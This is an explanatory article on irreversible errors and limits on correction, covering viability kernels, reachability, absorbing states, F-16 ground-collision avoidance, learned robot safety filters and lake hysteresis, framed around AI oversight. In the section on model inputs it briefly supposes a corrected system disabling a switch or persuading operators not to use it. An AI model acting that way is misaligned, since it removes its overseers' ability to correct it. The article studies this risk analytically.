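# Irreversible errors in AI: viability kernels, reachability and absorbing states as limits on correction

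## Recoverable regions, viability kernels and absorbing states

An error is irreversible if no available action can return the system to an acceptable condition. How bad things look now is a poor guide to whether an error is irreversible. A ship that heels over alarmingly may right itself, while a fish stock that still feeds a town may already be too small to recover, even if all fishing stops.

Mathematicians and engineers have three related ways to determine whether a system can still recover from an error. Viability theory identifies the states from which a system can stay within given limits forever. Reachability analysis works backwards from a bad outcome to the states that lead to it. Absorbing-state analysis, from probability theory, identifies states that a system never leaves once it has entered them. These methods matter for artificial intelligence because much of AI safety in practice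 relies on feedback. People notice that something has gone wrong, then retrain the model, halt the agent or change the rules. This works only while some correction is strong enough and arrives soon enough to reverse the error.

### When correction has a limit

The simplest system that feedback can lose has one number in it. Let x be the size of an error, such as the tilt of a broomstick that somebody is balancing on a palm. If nobody interferes, the error grows in proportion to its own size, at a rate a. A corrector (a person or a device) pushes back with a correction u, whose strength can never exceed some maximum U. Writing x′ for the rate at which the error changes,

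x′ = ax + u, with a > 0 and |u| ≤ U.

Take away the maximum and feedback always wins. The corrector can set u = −(a + m)x, which turns the equation into x′ = −mx, and the error then dies away from any starting point at whatever rate m the designer likes. With the maximum in place this recipe fails for large errors, because it calls for more force than there is. Suppose x is positive. The hardest possible push back is u = −U, and under it the error changes at the rate ax − U. That is negative, so that the error shrinks, only if x is smaller than U/a. At exactly U/a the full correction holds the error still. Above U/a the error grows even though the corrector is doing everything it can. The same holds with the signs reversed, so the errors that the corrector can contain are those with

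|x| ≤ U/a.

Azmi, Kunisch and Rodrigues (2021), in *Saturated feedback stabilizability to trajectories for the Schlögl parabolic equation*, prove that no schedule of corrections u, however it varies over time, can avoid this. The squared error changes at the rate 2ax² + 2ux. The correction can lower that rate by at most 2U|x|, so the rate is at least 2|x|(a|x| − U), which is positive whenever |x| exceeds U/a.

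If a is 0.1 per second and U is 1, the limit is 10. Under full correction, an error of 9 reaches zero after 23 seconds and an error of 9.9 after 46, but an error of 10.1 never reaches zero. After ten seconds, the error of 9.9 has fallen only to 9.73 and the error of 10.1 has risen only to 10.27, so an observer with a slightly noisy instrument could easily confuse them. After 46 seconds, the first is at zero and the second is at about 20.

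Delay lowers the limit. If the corrector needs τ seconds to act after discovering an error, the error grows by a factor of e^(aτ) during that time, so the largest error it can still correct is (U/a)e^(−aτ), measured at discovery. In the example, a delay of seven seconds cuts the limit roughly in half.

So does any outside push that the corrector does not control. Add a disturbance d, of size at most D, to the right-hand side of the equation. In the worst case it pushes outwards all the time and cancels D of the available correction, and the errors that the corrector can be sure of containing are then those with

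|x| ≤ (U − D)/a.

With D = 0.4, the corrector can guarantee recovery only from errors below 6, instead of 10. It may still recover from an error of 8 if the disturbance happens to be mild. It cannot recover from errors beyond (U + D)/a, which is 14 here, even when the disturbance helps. If D is larger than U, the corrector cannot guarantee control of the error even when it starts at zero.

*Respect the Unstable*, a lecture by Stein (2003), a control engineer at Honeywell, is partly about this limit. Stein argues that an unstable system under bounded control is stable only locally, whether the bound is on how fast a control can move or on how hard it can push. One of the lecture's examples is the Chernobyl reactor, which was unstable at low power because steam in its cooling tubes strengthened the nuclear reaction and a stronger reaction made more steam. On the night of the accident in April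 1986, the operators had pulled out nearly all the control rods, which damp the reaction, leaving six to eight in place against a required minimum of 30. They had also switched off several of the circuits that would have shut the reactor down automatically. When steam began to build up, the power controller drove in all three banks of rods available to it at full speed, but power still rose to an estimated hundred times the reactor's rating. Stein puts the growth rate in the last seconds at between 1.5 and 2 per second, so power doubled about every 0.4 seconds.

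Stein calls this a very simplified reading of the accident. It does show that U need not be a fixed property of the machine, which is not apparent from the formula. The operators had lowered U themselves. By Stein's account, an automatic shutdown could still have saved the plant after the sixth of the eight events on the lecture's list if the circuits had been live.

Azmi and colleagues mainly study a model of chemical reactions in which small errors grow but the system's own dynamics pull very large errors back. They prove that, in this model, some finite maximum correction is enough from every starting point. A hard limit like U/a therefore requires errors to keep growing however large they get, and many real systems don't behave that way.

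The other result comes from a simulation in which Azmi and colleagues gave two controllers the same maximum correction. One applied a fixed formula, capped at the maximum, while the other repeatedly planned a short way ahead. At a maximum of about 2.7, the planner brought the system onto its target and the formula did not. At about 1.6, both failed. A correction can therefore fail because the controller chose badly. Showing that a state is unrecoverable requires showing that every possible choice would have failed, so the two failures at 1.6 are not enough.

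### The viability kernel

The following terms extend these ideas to systems described by more than one number. The *state* of a system is everything about it now that affects what it can do next. For a real broomstick, this includes its motion as well as its tilt, because a stick that is already falling needs a harder push than one that is momentarily still at the same angle. A *control* is an action the corrector can choose, and *control authority* is how strongly the corrector can push the system. A *disturbance* is an influence the corrector does not choose, including an opponent's actions. The *constraint set*, usually written K, contains the states that somebody has judged acceptable.

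Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre (2011), in *Viability Theory*, date the theory to 1976 and to an attempt to translate the title of Jacques Monod's book *Chance and Necessity* into mathematics. The translation fits on one line:

x′(t) ∈ F(x(t)) and x(t) ∈ K, for all t ≥ 0.

The part before the "and" stands for chance. F(x) is the set of velocities open to the system in state x, so one starting point can have many futures. In the system above, F(x) is the interval from ax − U to ax + U. The part after the "and" stands for necessity, since the state must lie in K at every moment.

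Jean-Pierre Aubin, the French mathematician behind the theory, had economies and living things in mind more than machines. *Viability Theory* (Aubin, 1991) describes constraints that the state must obey at each instant under "death penalty". The approach requires neither a forecast of the future nor a single decision-maker who optimises anything. *A Nontechnical Presentation of Viability Theory* (Aubin, 1982) the explains that well inside the acceptable region, any control works and the system can keep its old one. If the state reaches the boundary with an outward velocity, there is a crisis, which can be resolved by finding another control that pushes the state back in or by enlarging the acceptable region. If both fail, the trajectory "dies".

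The exact condition for staying inside was already known by then. Aubin (1985), in *Smooth and Heavy Solutions to Control Problems*, defines a *viability domain* as a set in which, at every point, at least one available velocity does not lead out of the set. Aubin credits Georges Haddad with the 1981 theorem that from every point of a closed viability domain, at least one path stays inside forever. Nagumo had proved this in 1943 for systems with only one available velocity in each state. Aubin also states that a largest closed viability domain exists. Both results require the available velocities to form a convex set, so that any mixture of two available velocities is also available. Frankowska and Quincampoix (1990), in *Viability Kernels of Differential Inclusions with Constraints*, give the largest closed viability domain inside the constraint set K its usual name, the *viability kernel*.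 It consists of the states from which at least one sequence of controls keeps the system in K forever.

The definition gives the same limit as before. For the interval of errors from −c to c, the lowest available velocity at the upper end is ac − U. This velocity does not lead out of the interval if it is zero or negative, which requires c to be at most U/a. The largest interval that passes the test therefore ends at U/a. If U/a = 10 and the constraint allows errors up to 15, the kernel still ends at 10, and errors between 10 and 15 are acceptable now but certain to become unacceptable. If the constraint allows errors only up to 5, the whole constraint set is viable, and an error of 7 violates the constraint even though the corrector can bring it back.

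The first of these settings is a problem for Aubin's picture, in which a system keeps its old control until a crisis at the boundary. Waiting that long is safe if the constraint set K is itself a viability domain. Otherwise, the system has to change its control earlier, at the edge of the viability kernel, because once the state reaches the boundary of K, no control can keep it inside.

*Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021) gives the example of a lake and the farms beside it. The constraint set requires that the lake stay clear of the algae that feed on farm runoff and that the farms stay in business. From a state outside the kernel, every policy, even the most severe, eventually leads to a spoiled lake or to farms that go out of business.

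A violation is unavoidable from any state outside the kernel, but it is not necessarily permanent. For example, a car approaching a stop line at 20 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. At speed v, it needs v²/16 metres. The kernel contains every combination of speed and distance that leaves at least that much road. If the car is travelling at 20 metres per second with only 20 metres left, it has not yet broken any rule, but it will cross the line whatever the driver does. The driver can then reverse back over the line. If the line were a cliff edge, the kernel would be the same, but the driver could not reverse after crossing it.

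Distinguishing the stop line from the cliff requires a second set, the *recoverable region*. It contains the states from which some sequence of controls leads into the viability kernel, even if the system breaks the constraints on the way. Its edge is the *point of no return*. In the stop line example, the recoverable region includes the car that overshoots, while in the cliff example it is no larger than the kernel. The formal counterpart in viability theory is the *capture basin*, which *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017) defines alongside the kernel. The capture basin of a target set is the set of states from which at least one path reaches the target. The recoverable region is the capture basin of the kernel when the constraints do not apply along the way.

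Under Aubin's "death penalty", a system dies the first time it violates a constraint, so there is no need to define a recoverable region. This assumption suits organisms better than software, where an operator can often restore an earlier version. Many arguments about whether an AI failure would be irreversible depend on whether the violation itself rules out recovery, as Aubin assumes, or can still be corrected.

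In the original formulation, F combines what a corrector can choose with what may simply happen, so a state counts as viable if one possible future stays in K, even if nobody can choose that future. Aubin and colleagues separate the two in the 2011 book. They call the influences that nobody chooses "tyches", after the Greek word for chance, and distinguish states from which at least one future is acceptable from states from which all futures are. For a corrector who faces disturbances, the useful notion lies between these two conditions. *Robust Viability Analysis of a Controlled Epidemiological Model* (2017) defines a *robust viability kernel*, which contains a state only if a single strategy satisfies the constraints in every scenario. The strategy may react to events as they happen, but it may not depend on guessing the scenario in advance. The limit (U − D)/a is the edge of such a kernel.

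### Finding the kernel by deletion

For a system with finitely many states and steps, anyone can compute the kernel with a pencil. Take five states, of which 5 is failure, with these possible moves:

```
1 -> 1 or 2
2 -> 1 or 3
3 -> 4
4 -> 5
5 -> 5
```

The corrector chooses between the moves in any state that has two. The constraint set K contains every state except failure, so K = {1, 2, 3, 4}. The method deletes every state that has no move into the remaining set, and repeats this until nothing changes.

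- In the first round state 4 goes, because its only move is to 5, which lies outside K. The set left over is {1, 2, 3}.
- In the second round state 3 goes, because its only move is to 4, which is no longer there. That leaves {1, 2}.
- In the third round nothing goes. From 1 the system can stay at 1, and from 2 it can return to 1.

The kernel is {1, 2}. States 3 and 4 are outside it, although nothing has failed in either. The last decision that matters is in state 2, and failure follows three moves after a wrong choice there. An alarm that sounds only at failure, in state 5, would be too late. So would an alarm in state 3, where the corrector has only one option. The alarm therefore has to be in state 2. Deletion also shows how to respond once the alarm has sounded. The corrector can make any available move in state 1 but must go back from state 2.

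Here the recoverable region is also {1, 2}, since 3 and 4 lead only to 5 and 5 leads nowhere. If we add a move from 5 to 1, representing restoration from a backup, the deletions don't change, because 5 is still unacceptable and 3 and 4 still lead only to it. The kernel therefore remains {1, 2}, but all five states are now recoverable. A wrong choice in state 2 now leads to a failure and then a restoration, whereas before the failure was permanent.

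The deletion rule is stricter when there are disturbances: a state stays only if some control keeps *every* possible next state in the set. Suppose that trying to return from 2 to 1 sometimes leads to 3 instead. Then state 2 is deleted too, and the kernel shrinks to {1}. If the system can also drift from 1 to 2 whatever the corrector does, state 1 is deleted as well and the kernel is empty.

Frankowska and Quincampoix worked out the same procedure for systems that move continuously. They look for points on the boundary of K where every available velocity leads outwards, instead of states without a good move. Deleting only these points from an ordinary solid region achieves nothing, because together they form a layer with no thickness, and taking the closure of what remains restores the region. So they cut out a ball around each point, small enough to contain no viable state. They calculate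 its radius mainly from the gap between the available velocities and the nearest direction that would not lead out, the system's top speed, and how sharply the available velocities change from one state to the next. They then prove that repeated cutting leaves exactly the viability kernel.

With finitely many states, the deletions stop after finitely many rounds. In the continuous case they may go on forever, so the calculation has to be cut short. Every set in the sequence contains the kernel, so a calculation that stops early is too optimistic, and some states it classifies as safe are doomed. *Ecosystem Viable Yields* (2011), which deals with managing fisheries and other harvested species, uses the opposite kind of approximation. Any viability domain inside the acceptable set is part of the kernel, so finding even a small one gives a region that is certainly safe, though perhaps needlessly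 cautious. The cautious approximation is clearly better for decisions about irreversible harm.

The deletions also trace failure backwards, from 5 to 4 to 3. The set {3, 4, 5} is a *backward reachable set*, the states from which the system will enter a given set under stated assumptions about controls and disturbances. Engineers who need guarantees against the worst disturbance in continuous time, especially for aircraft, usually compute the backward reachable set directly.

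### Absorbing states and the arithmetic of repeated risk

An *absorbing state* is one that the system never leaves once it enters. State 5 is absorbing as long as there is no backup. States 3 and 4 are not absorbing, because the system leaves them at the next step, but they are also unrecoverable. A search for absorbing states alone would therefore miss most of the unrecoverable states. Together, the unrecoverable states form a trap, meaning that no control leads from any of them to a recoverable state. If one did, the corrector could use it and then continue into the kernel, so the first state would have been recoverable.

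An absorbing state need not be bad. A finished job is absorbing, and so is a permanently switched-off machine. A *safe stop*, an action that is always available and ends the activity without harm, leads to an absorbing state inside the constraint set. Any state from which the corrector can be sure of making a safe stop belongs to the kernel, however bad the other possible outcomes are.

Absorbing states are most useful for describing systems that move between states at random. In a *Markov chain*, a system moves between states with fixed probabilities that depend only on its present state. For example, a system might be working, faulty or lost. At each step, a working system has a 0.1 probability of becoming faulty. If it is faulty, the operators repair it with probability 0.8, it stays faulty with probability 0.1, and it enters the lost state, which is absorbing, with probability 0.1.

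Let W be the expected number of steps until loss for a working system, and F the same for a faulty one. Each is one step plus whatever is to be expected after that step, and from "lost" there is nothing more to wait for:

```
W = 1 + 0.9 W + 0.1 F
F = 1 + 0.8 W + 0.1 F
```

The upper equation simplifies to W = 10 + F. Substituting this into the lower one gives F = 90, so W = 100. A more intuitive calculation gives the same figure. A fault ends in loss with probability 0.1/0.9, or one in nine, so the system goes through nine faults on average. Each fault, together with the working spell before it, lasts a little over 11 steps on average, so nine of them take 100 steps.

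If the operators improve their response to faults so that the chance of loss per faulty step falls to 0.01 and the chance of repair rises to 0.89, the same calculation gives 1,000 steps.

| | Loss chance 0.1 | Loss chance 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a fault ends in loss | 1 in 9 | 1 in 90 |
| Expected steps until loss | 100 | 1,000 |
| Chance of lasting 1,000 steps | about 1 in 25,000 | about 37% |
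| Share of time spent working, while it survives | about 90% | about 90% |
| Chance of eventual loss | 100% | 100% |

As long as neither has been lost, the systems in the last two rows have nearly identical records. Both work about nine-tenths of the time and recover from faults within a step or so. Uptime alone would not reveal that one has ten times the life expectancy of the other. They differ in how likely a fault is to end in loss, and the only direct evidence of that comes from an actual loss or a close study of faults that nearly led to one.

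Eventual loss is certain in both columns because the risk per fault never changes. The chance of surviving n faults is (8/9)ⁿ in one case and (89/90)ⁿ in the other, and both approach zero as n grows. Better repair delays the loss, considerably in this example, and the delay can be useful. The system has a chance of avoiding loss forever only if the risk per fault keeps falling. If the risk started at one in nine and halved after every fault, the chance of never being lost would be about 79%.

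The strict deletion rule treats chance as an opponent who may pick any move with a positive probability. It deletes the faulty state, which can lead to loss, and then the working state, which can lead to the faulty one, so the robust kernel is empty. The result is the same for both columns, and it would be the same if the chance of loss were one in a billion. Worst-case analysis shows whether a guarantee exists. Where none does, only probabilities can distinguish a system likely to last a week from one likely to outlast its operators. Hardly any of the AI systems that worry people come with guarantees, so it is worth doing both worst-case and probabilistic analysis for each.

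### A model, a list of controls and a judgement

None of these calculations can start without three inputs, and each of them can be wrong in its own way.

One is a model of how the system moves. In the simple example, an engineer who takes the growth rate to be 0.1 when it is really 0.11 will put the limit at 10 instead of 9.1, and will wait too long with an error of 9.5, believing it can still be corrected. Aubin's theory requires the full range of what the system can do next from each state, though not a forecast of what it will do. Engineers can measure this range for machines. For societies and economies, Aubin warned in 1991 that it was too early to apply the theory in the engineering sense. By the time of the 2011 book, researchers had computed safety envelopes for landing aircraft and run field trials with a small submarine, but the applications were mostly to vehicles. Some models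 also leave out a feature that determines whether the system can recover. A lake may need far cleaner water to recover than it needed to stay clear, an effect called hysteresis, and a model that assumes the two thresholds are the same will overstate the recoverable region.

The recoverable region also depends on which controls are listed. Leaving out a usable control can make a state look unrecoverable when it is not, as when a plan for a runaway program omits cutting the power. Including a control that would not work in practice is probably more dangerous, because it can make an unrecoverable state look recoverable. The designers of the Chernobyl reactor could have listed automatic shutdown as an available control because the design included it. But a control should be listed for a given state only if, in that state, somebody can and will use it, and it works. This is harder to judge when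 the system being corrected can itself affect which controls are available, by disabling a switch or persuading the operator not to use it.

The remaining input is a judgement about what is acceptable, which mathematics does not supply. *Ecosystem Viable Yields* leaves it to a decision-maker to describe the acceptable configurations, which cover controls as well as states because a remedy can also be unacceptable. Loosening the judgement never shrinks the kernel and often enlarges it. In the lake example, there are more ways to save the water if the farms don't have to survive. Aubin's second way out of a crisis, enlarging the acceptable region, works the same way. This is sometimes wise, and sometimes it only relabels a loss as acceptable. Two people can agree on every fact about a lake or an AI system and still disagree about where its point of no return lies, because they want different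 things to survive.

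## An aircraft that takes over to avoid the ground

The F-16 fighter carries a computer that calculates whether the aircraft can still pull up in time, and takes the controls from the pilot just before it is too late. This Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) is meant to prevent accidents in which a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground, usually because the pilot is disoriented, distracted or unconscious from the forces of a hard turn. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, a page by one of the system's developers, attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such accidents. A crashed aircraft cannot return to flight, so the recoverable region is no larger than the viability kernel.

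### The height that a pull-up needs

Suppose an aircraft is descending at v metres per second and can accelerate upwards at a. It stops descending after v/a seconds, and its average rate of descent in that time is v/2, so it loses a height of

v²/(2a).

Auto-GCAS pulls up at 5 g, or 49 metres per second squared. At 150 metres per second, the height needed would be about 230 metres if gravity is ignored. But 1 g of the pull only offsets gravity, which leaves about 40 metres per second squared and raises the height needed to about 281 metres. A designer who made that mistake would start the pull-up 51 metres too low, or a third of a second too late.

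The height needed to stop a descent grows with the square of the descent speed, so no fixed altitude works as a trigger. With the same upward acceleration of 40 metres per second squared, an aircraft descending at 75 metres per second needs 70 metres to level off, and one descending at 300 metres per second needs 1,125.

The formula also underestimates the height lost in a pull-out. An aircraft may have to roll upright before it can pull up, the pull takes time to build, and in a steep dive part of the lift pushes the aircraft forwards instead of up. For a 45-degree dive at 550 knots with an immediate 7 g pull, the formula gives a loss of about 340 metres. The F-16's flight manual gives about 610 metres, according to the U.S. Air Force's *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2021) on a fatal crash in Michigan.

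### Predicting the escape

Auto-GCAS therefore simulates the recovery instead of using a formula. Skoog described the method for NASA in *Flight Testing ACAT/FRRP* (2009). The computer takes terrain heights from a stored map of the ground ahead, sorts them by distance and keeps only the highest point at each distance, which reduces the terrain to a single outline. It also simulates one escape manoeuvre from the aircraft's current position and motion, accounting for its weight, configuration and available thrust. The manoeuvre is a short delay, a roll to wings level, a 5 g pull and a climb. The computer then compares the simulated path with the outline, allowing for errors in both. If the path comes too close, an autopilot flies the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot.

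Engineers measure how close the aircraft is to the limit by the *available reaction time*, which is how long the recovery can still be delayed and work. Amy Burns, who managed the programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Air Force Magazine that test pilots did not want to get closer to the ground than about 1.5 seconds. Her team set the system to take over with between 0.8 and 0.25 seconds left. At a descent rate of 150 metres per second, that is between 120 and 38 metres above the lowest height at which the manoeuvre still works. Because a computer can react in that time and a pilot cannot, the computer's recoverable region is slightly larger than the pilot's, and the system takes over in the strip between the two.

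The system tests only one manoeuvre, so a state that fails the test may still be recoverable. The first pilot it saved also pulled back on the stick, reached 7 g and levelled out about 510 metres above the ground, some 400 metres higher than the autopilot would have alone. One manoeuvre is enough for fighters because they climb so well. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* explains that slower aircraft need at least three: a straight climb, a climbing left turn and a climbing right turn.

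Skoog ranks preventing collisions third among the design priorities, below doing no harm and not impeding the pilot. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* also ranks avoiding nuisance above recovering the aircraft. This order makes sense because pilots can switch off Auto-GCAS, and if it interrupted them too often, it might not be on when they needed it. Engineers had already put six warning systems on the F-16, but Burns found that the accident rate per flight hour had not changed. The warnings often came so early that pilots ignored them or switched them off, and they couldn't help a pilot who was unconscious.

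### Saves, unwanted activations and crashes

Tal Galaor, head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, gave the latest count in December 2026 while announcing that Israel's F-16s would get the system. Galaor said it had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives a count of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014.

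Counting a save requires judging what would have happened without the system. This is easy when nobody else could have acted. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, for example, describes a trainee who had lost consciousness under g-forces. The judgement is harder when the pilot was awake and pulling up, but the system takes over so late that probably few of these pilots would have recovered unaided.

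There is less evidence on unwanted activations. A pilot quoted by Fighter Sweep, a military aviation website, counted three in 1,000 flying hours in one squadron, and recalled many early complaints from pilots making low gun attacks on ground targets. That rate may not hold for the whole fleet, but it compares well with results for a version that NASA designed for light aircraft. Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System*, found that this version prevented 98.5% of collisions in more than 60,000 simulated conditions. When they ran it on recorded data from more than 8,000 real flights, they found that it would have intervened needlessly on over 30% of them, especially near airports, where aircraft descend towards the ground on purpose. Altunkaya and Ozkol (2025), in *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design*, argue that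 researchers have given unwanted activations too little attention.

According to the FAA VAIL Project, no F-16 with Auto-GCAS had flown into the ground under control in more than eight years. That category excludes crashes that begin with an equipment failure. In May 2023, an F-16 in South Korea had a partial electrical failure 11 seconds after take-off. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* (2024), the pilot lost the inertial navigation, the radio and Auto-GCAS itself within 30 seconds. The pilot was in cloud, with two horizon displays that disagreed, and could not tell which way was up. The pilot judged the aircraft too low and too steep to save and ejected at about 220 metres. A single fault had disabled both the pilot's instruments and the system meant to act when the pilot could not.

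The F-16 in the Michigan crash of December 2020 did not have Auto-GCAS. The pilot became disoriented at night while trying to realign a faulty navigation system. At one point the aircraft was in a 45-degree dive about 2,300 metres above sea level. An immediate 7 g pull-up would have used about 610 metres of altitude, and even the 4 g that the pilot eventually reached would have used at most about 1,200. The aircraft was therefore still recoverable at that point, but the dive steepened to nearly vertical before it hit the ground.

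The aircraft had a warning system that compared its height with the height needed for a 4 g pull-up. This was the right comparison, but the system measured height with a radar on the aircraft's belly, which did not point at the ground in such a steep, banked dive. The accident board concluded that the system would have given no warning. Auto-GCAS might not have helped either. It relies on satellite and inertial navigation, and the pilot had no satellite signal and had announced that he was switching the inertial unit off to try again. Auto-GCAS disables itself when its sensor data is unreliable, under the rule of doing no harm.

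Other air forces are still waiting for the system. After one of Taiwan's F-16Vs crashed into the sea in January 2026, Taiwan's military wrote to the US Air Force's chief of staff asking for faster installation, according to 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026). The two sides have been testing new flight software since July.

### Playing against the worst disturbance

Auto-GCAS checks one manoeuvre from one state at a time, whereas *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* covers every manoeuvre from every state, under every disturbance within stated bounds.

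It starts from a *margin function* ℓ(x), which is negative in failed states and zero or positive in acceptable ones. For the aircraft, ℓ can simply be the height above the ground. The *value function* V(x) is the lowest margin that the system will ever reach from state x if the corrector makes the best possible choices and the disturbance makes the worst:

V(x) = max over controls, min over disturbances, of the lowest ℓ(x(t)) for t ≥ 0.

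This is a game between two players, the corrector and the disturbance. Neither knows the other's future moves, but by the usual cautious convention the disturbance can respond to the corrector's current move. In many vehicle models, the effects of control and disturbance add together, so it makes no difference who moves first.

If the system moves according to x′ = f(x, u, d), where u is the control and d the disturbance, the value function satisfies

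min { ℓ(x) − V(x), max over u, min over d, of ∇V(x)·f(x, u, d) } = 0.

The expression ∇V·f is the rate at which V changes as the system moves. The equation requires that neither quantity in the braces is negative and that at least one is zero. The difference ℓ − V cannot be negative because the worst margin from now on cannot be better than the present one. The rate cannot be negative because good control can always stop V from falling. V equals ℓ if the present moment is the worst, and if the worst is still to come, the corrector can at best hold V constant.

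To compute V, a program starts with V = ℓ, which includes no lookahead, and then lowers V wherever extending the lookahead by one short step gives a worse margin. It repeats this until nothing changes, much as the deletion method does for a finite list of states.

The pull-up has an exact solution. Let h be the height, and let a disturbance take up to D off the upward acceleration. For a descending aircraft,

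V = h − v²/(2(a − D)).

During a full pull against the worst disturbance, the height and the height still needed both fall at the rate v, so V stays constant, as the equation requires. Take an aircraft 300 metres up and descending at 150 metres per second, with a = 40. With no disturbance, V is 19, and the aircraft clears the ground by 19 metres. If D is 5, V is −21, and nobody can guarantee a recovery.

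The safe set, where V is zero or positive, is the viability kernel against the worst disturbance. The states with negative V make up the backward reachable set of a crash. The calculation also gives the best control in each state. A *safety filter* can use both results by letting another controller act freely and overriding it only when its next action would take the aircraft out of the safe set.

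Choosing D involves a trade-off. Raising it from 0 to 5 in the example raises the trigger height by 40 metres, so the filter acts about a quarter of a second earlier. If pilots normally go as close as 1.5 seconds from the limit, all the allowances for wind, map errors and sensor faults have to fit into that time, or the filter will interrupt ordinary flying.

### The cost of each extra dimension

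Most systems have no such formula for V, so a program has to store its value at the points of a grid and update every point repeatedly. With 100 points along each dimension, the two numbers in the pull-up example need 10,000 grid points. Three dimensions need a million points and six need a trillion, which take up about four terabytes of memory at four bytes each. The motion of a rigid aircraft has 12 dimensions, three each for position, orientation, velocity and rate of rotation, so its grid would need 10²⁴ points. A computer with a hundred times the speed and memory can handle just one more dimension.

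Auto-GCAS avoids this problem because it never maps the whole region. For one manoeuvre, it only has to determine which side of the boundary the aircraft is on now, and a single simulated path is enough.

### Learning the unsafe region from camera images

For a robot that must not spill a bag of sweets, even the margin function is hard to write down. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, have a robot learn it from camera images. They first train a *world model*, a neural network that compresses each image into a list of numbers, the *latent state*, and predicts how those numbers will change after each action. A second network learns to tell failed states from acceptable ones, and its output serves as the margin ℓ. The value function then satisfies a step-by-step version of the equation above:

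V(z) = min { ℓ(z), max over actions of the expected V at the next state }.

In one of their experiments the latent state has 544 numbers, too many for a grid, so they approximate V by reinforcement learning (trial and error) inside the world model's predictions, where a spill does no damage.

They first tested the method on a simulated car that moves at constant speed and must steer around an obstacle. Only three numbers describe the car's true state, so they could compare the result with an exact solution computed on a grid. The learned filter, which used images and the car's heading, classified states as safe or unsafe with an F1 score of 0.984 (1 is perfect). A learned filter that was given the true state scored 0.987. They then started the car from 250 states in which the exact controller could guarantee safety. The image-based filter kept the car safe in 240 of these runs and the other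 filter in 246.

In the next task, a simulated robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could push and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. In one sequence of 28 steps, the failure classifier detected a failure only at the end, when the blocks had fallen. The learned value function turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip. The researchers compared three methods over 50 attempts each: their filter; an unfiltered controller whose training had already penalised knocking blocks over; and SQRL, an earlier method that estimates the risk of failure and intervenes when that risk exceeds a chosen threshold.

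| Controller | Lifted the block safely | Knocked a block over | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, risk threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, risk threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The stricter SQRL threshold mostly stopped the robot from completing its task. The latent filter did better on both measures, but one attempt in five still ended in failure.

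The last task used a real robot arm and an open bag of Skittles. The training data contained 1,300 recordings, including 150 of deliberate spills. A controller trained on bad examples spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills were a single Skittle. A well-trained controller spilled one Skittle in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter did not interfere with good behaviour. The same filter also stopped a human operator from yanking the bag up by its closed end.

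An exact Hamilton-Jacobi solution guarantees that a system starting in the safe set can avoid failure, provided that the model is right and the disturbance stays within its bounds. The learned version loses this guarantee. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect solution of their equation would guarantee safety only relative to the data used to train the world model and the failure classifier. The equation also averages over the predicted outcomes of an action instead of assuming that an opponent picks the worst one. The learned solution is also imperfect, as the ten lost cars show.

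Gaps in the data can move the boundary either way. When the researchers left right turns out of the car's training data, the filter erred on the side of caution, classifying states as unsafe if only a right turn could save the car. If the data had left out a way of failing, the filter could have classified doomed states as safe.

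## A lake that stays polluted after the pollution stops

Unlike a crashed aircraft, a shallow lake can be beyond recovery while its water is still clear. The water can then turn turbid and stay that way even though the pollution has ended.

Phosphorus enters the lake in waste water and in runoff from fertilised fields, and feeds algae that cloud the water. *The Economics of Shallow Lakes* (Mäler, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw, 2000) describes how the plants on the lake bed then die for lack of light, and the water fleas that graze on the algae disappear with them. Meanwhile, the sediment stores phosphorus. According to the survey *Dynamics and Economics of Shallow Lakes* (2021), it releases little until the phosphorus reaches a critical level. Above that level, the release climbs steeply before levelling off, and the lake's own sediment fertilises it.

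At Shagawa Lake in Minnesota, a treatment plant built in 1973 cut the phosphorus entering the water from outside by 80%. By 1981 the lake had still not recovered, because phosphorus kept coming out of the sediment, according to the Resilience Alliance, a research network.

### Two lakes

The standard model has one equation:

x′ = a − bx + x²/(1 + x²).

Here x is the phosphorus in the water and its algae, and a is the inflow, which people control but cannot make negative. The term bx is what the lake loses through outflow and settling, and the last term is recycling from the sediment. The units are scaled so that recycling reaches half its maximum at x = 1. A low b means losses are weak compared with recycling. Time is also scaled, so the length of a time unit varies from lake to lake.

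If b = 0.4 and the inflow stops, the phosphorus level is at rest where losses equal recycling. This happens at x = 0 and where 0.4(1 + x²) = x, which gives x = 0.5 and x = 2. Below 0.5, losses exceed recycling and the lake clears. Between 0.5 and 2, recycling exceeds losses, so the phosphorus level rises towards 2 even with no inflow. The stable resting points, 0 and 2, each have a *basin of attraction*, the set of states from which the system moves to that point on its own. The border between the basins is at 0.5.

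Suppose people find the lake acceptable when x is at most 1. Stopping all inflow is the strongest correction they have, and it fails when x is above 0.5, so the viability kernel runs only from 0 to 0.5. The recoverable region also ends at 0.5. A lake at x = 0.6 still meets the standard, but x will rise above 1 after about seven time units even if nobody adds more phosphorus.

With b = 0.6 and no inflow, the only resting point is zero, so the lake clears from any state. It can still stay polluted after a small cut in inflow, though a larger cut clears it. If the inflow rises slowly, x rises slowly with it, up to about 0.41 at an inflow of 0.102. With slightly more inflow, x climbs to about 1.02. Reducing the inflow to 0.1 does not bring the clear water back. The inflow has to fall below about 0.090 before x drops to about 0.24. With the same inflow of 0.1, the lake may therefore rest at x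 = 1/3 or at x = 1, depending on its past. This dependence is called *hysteresis*.
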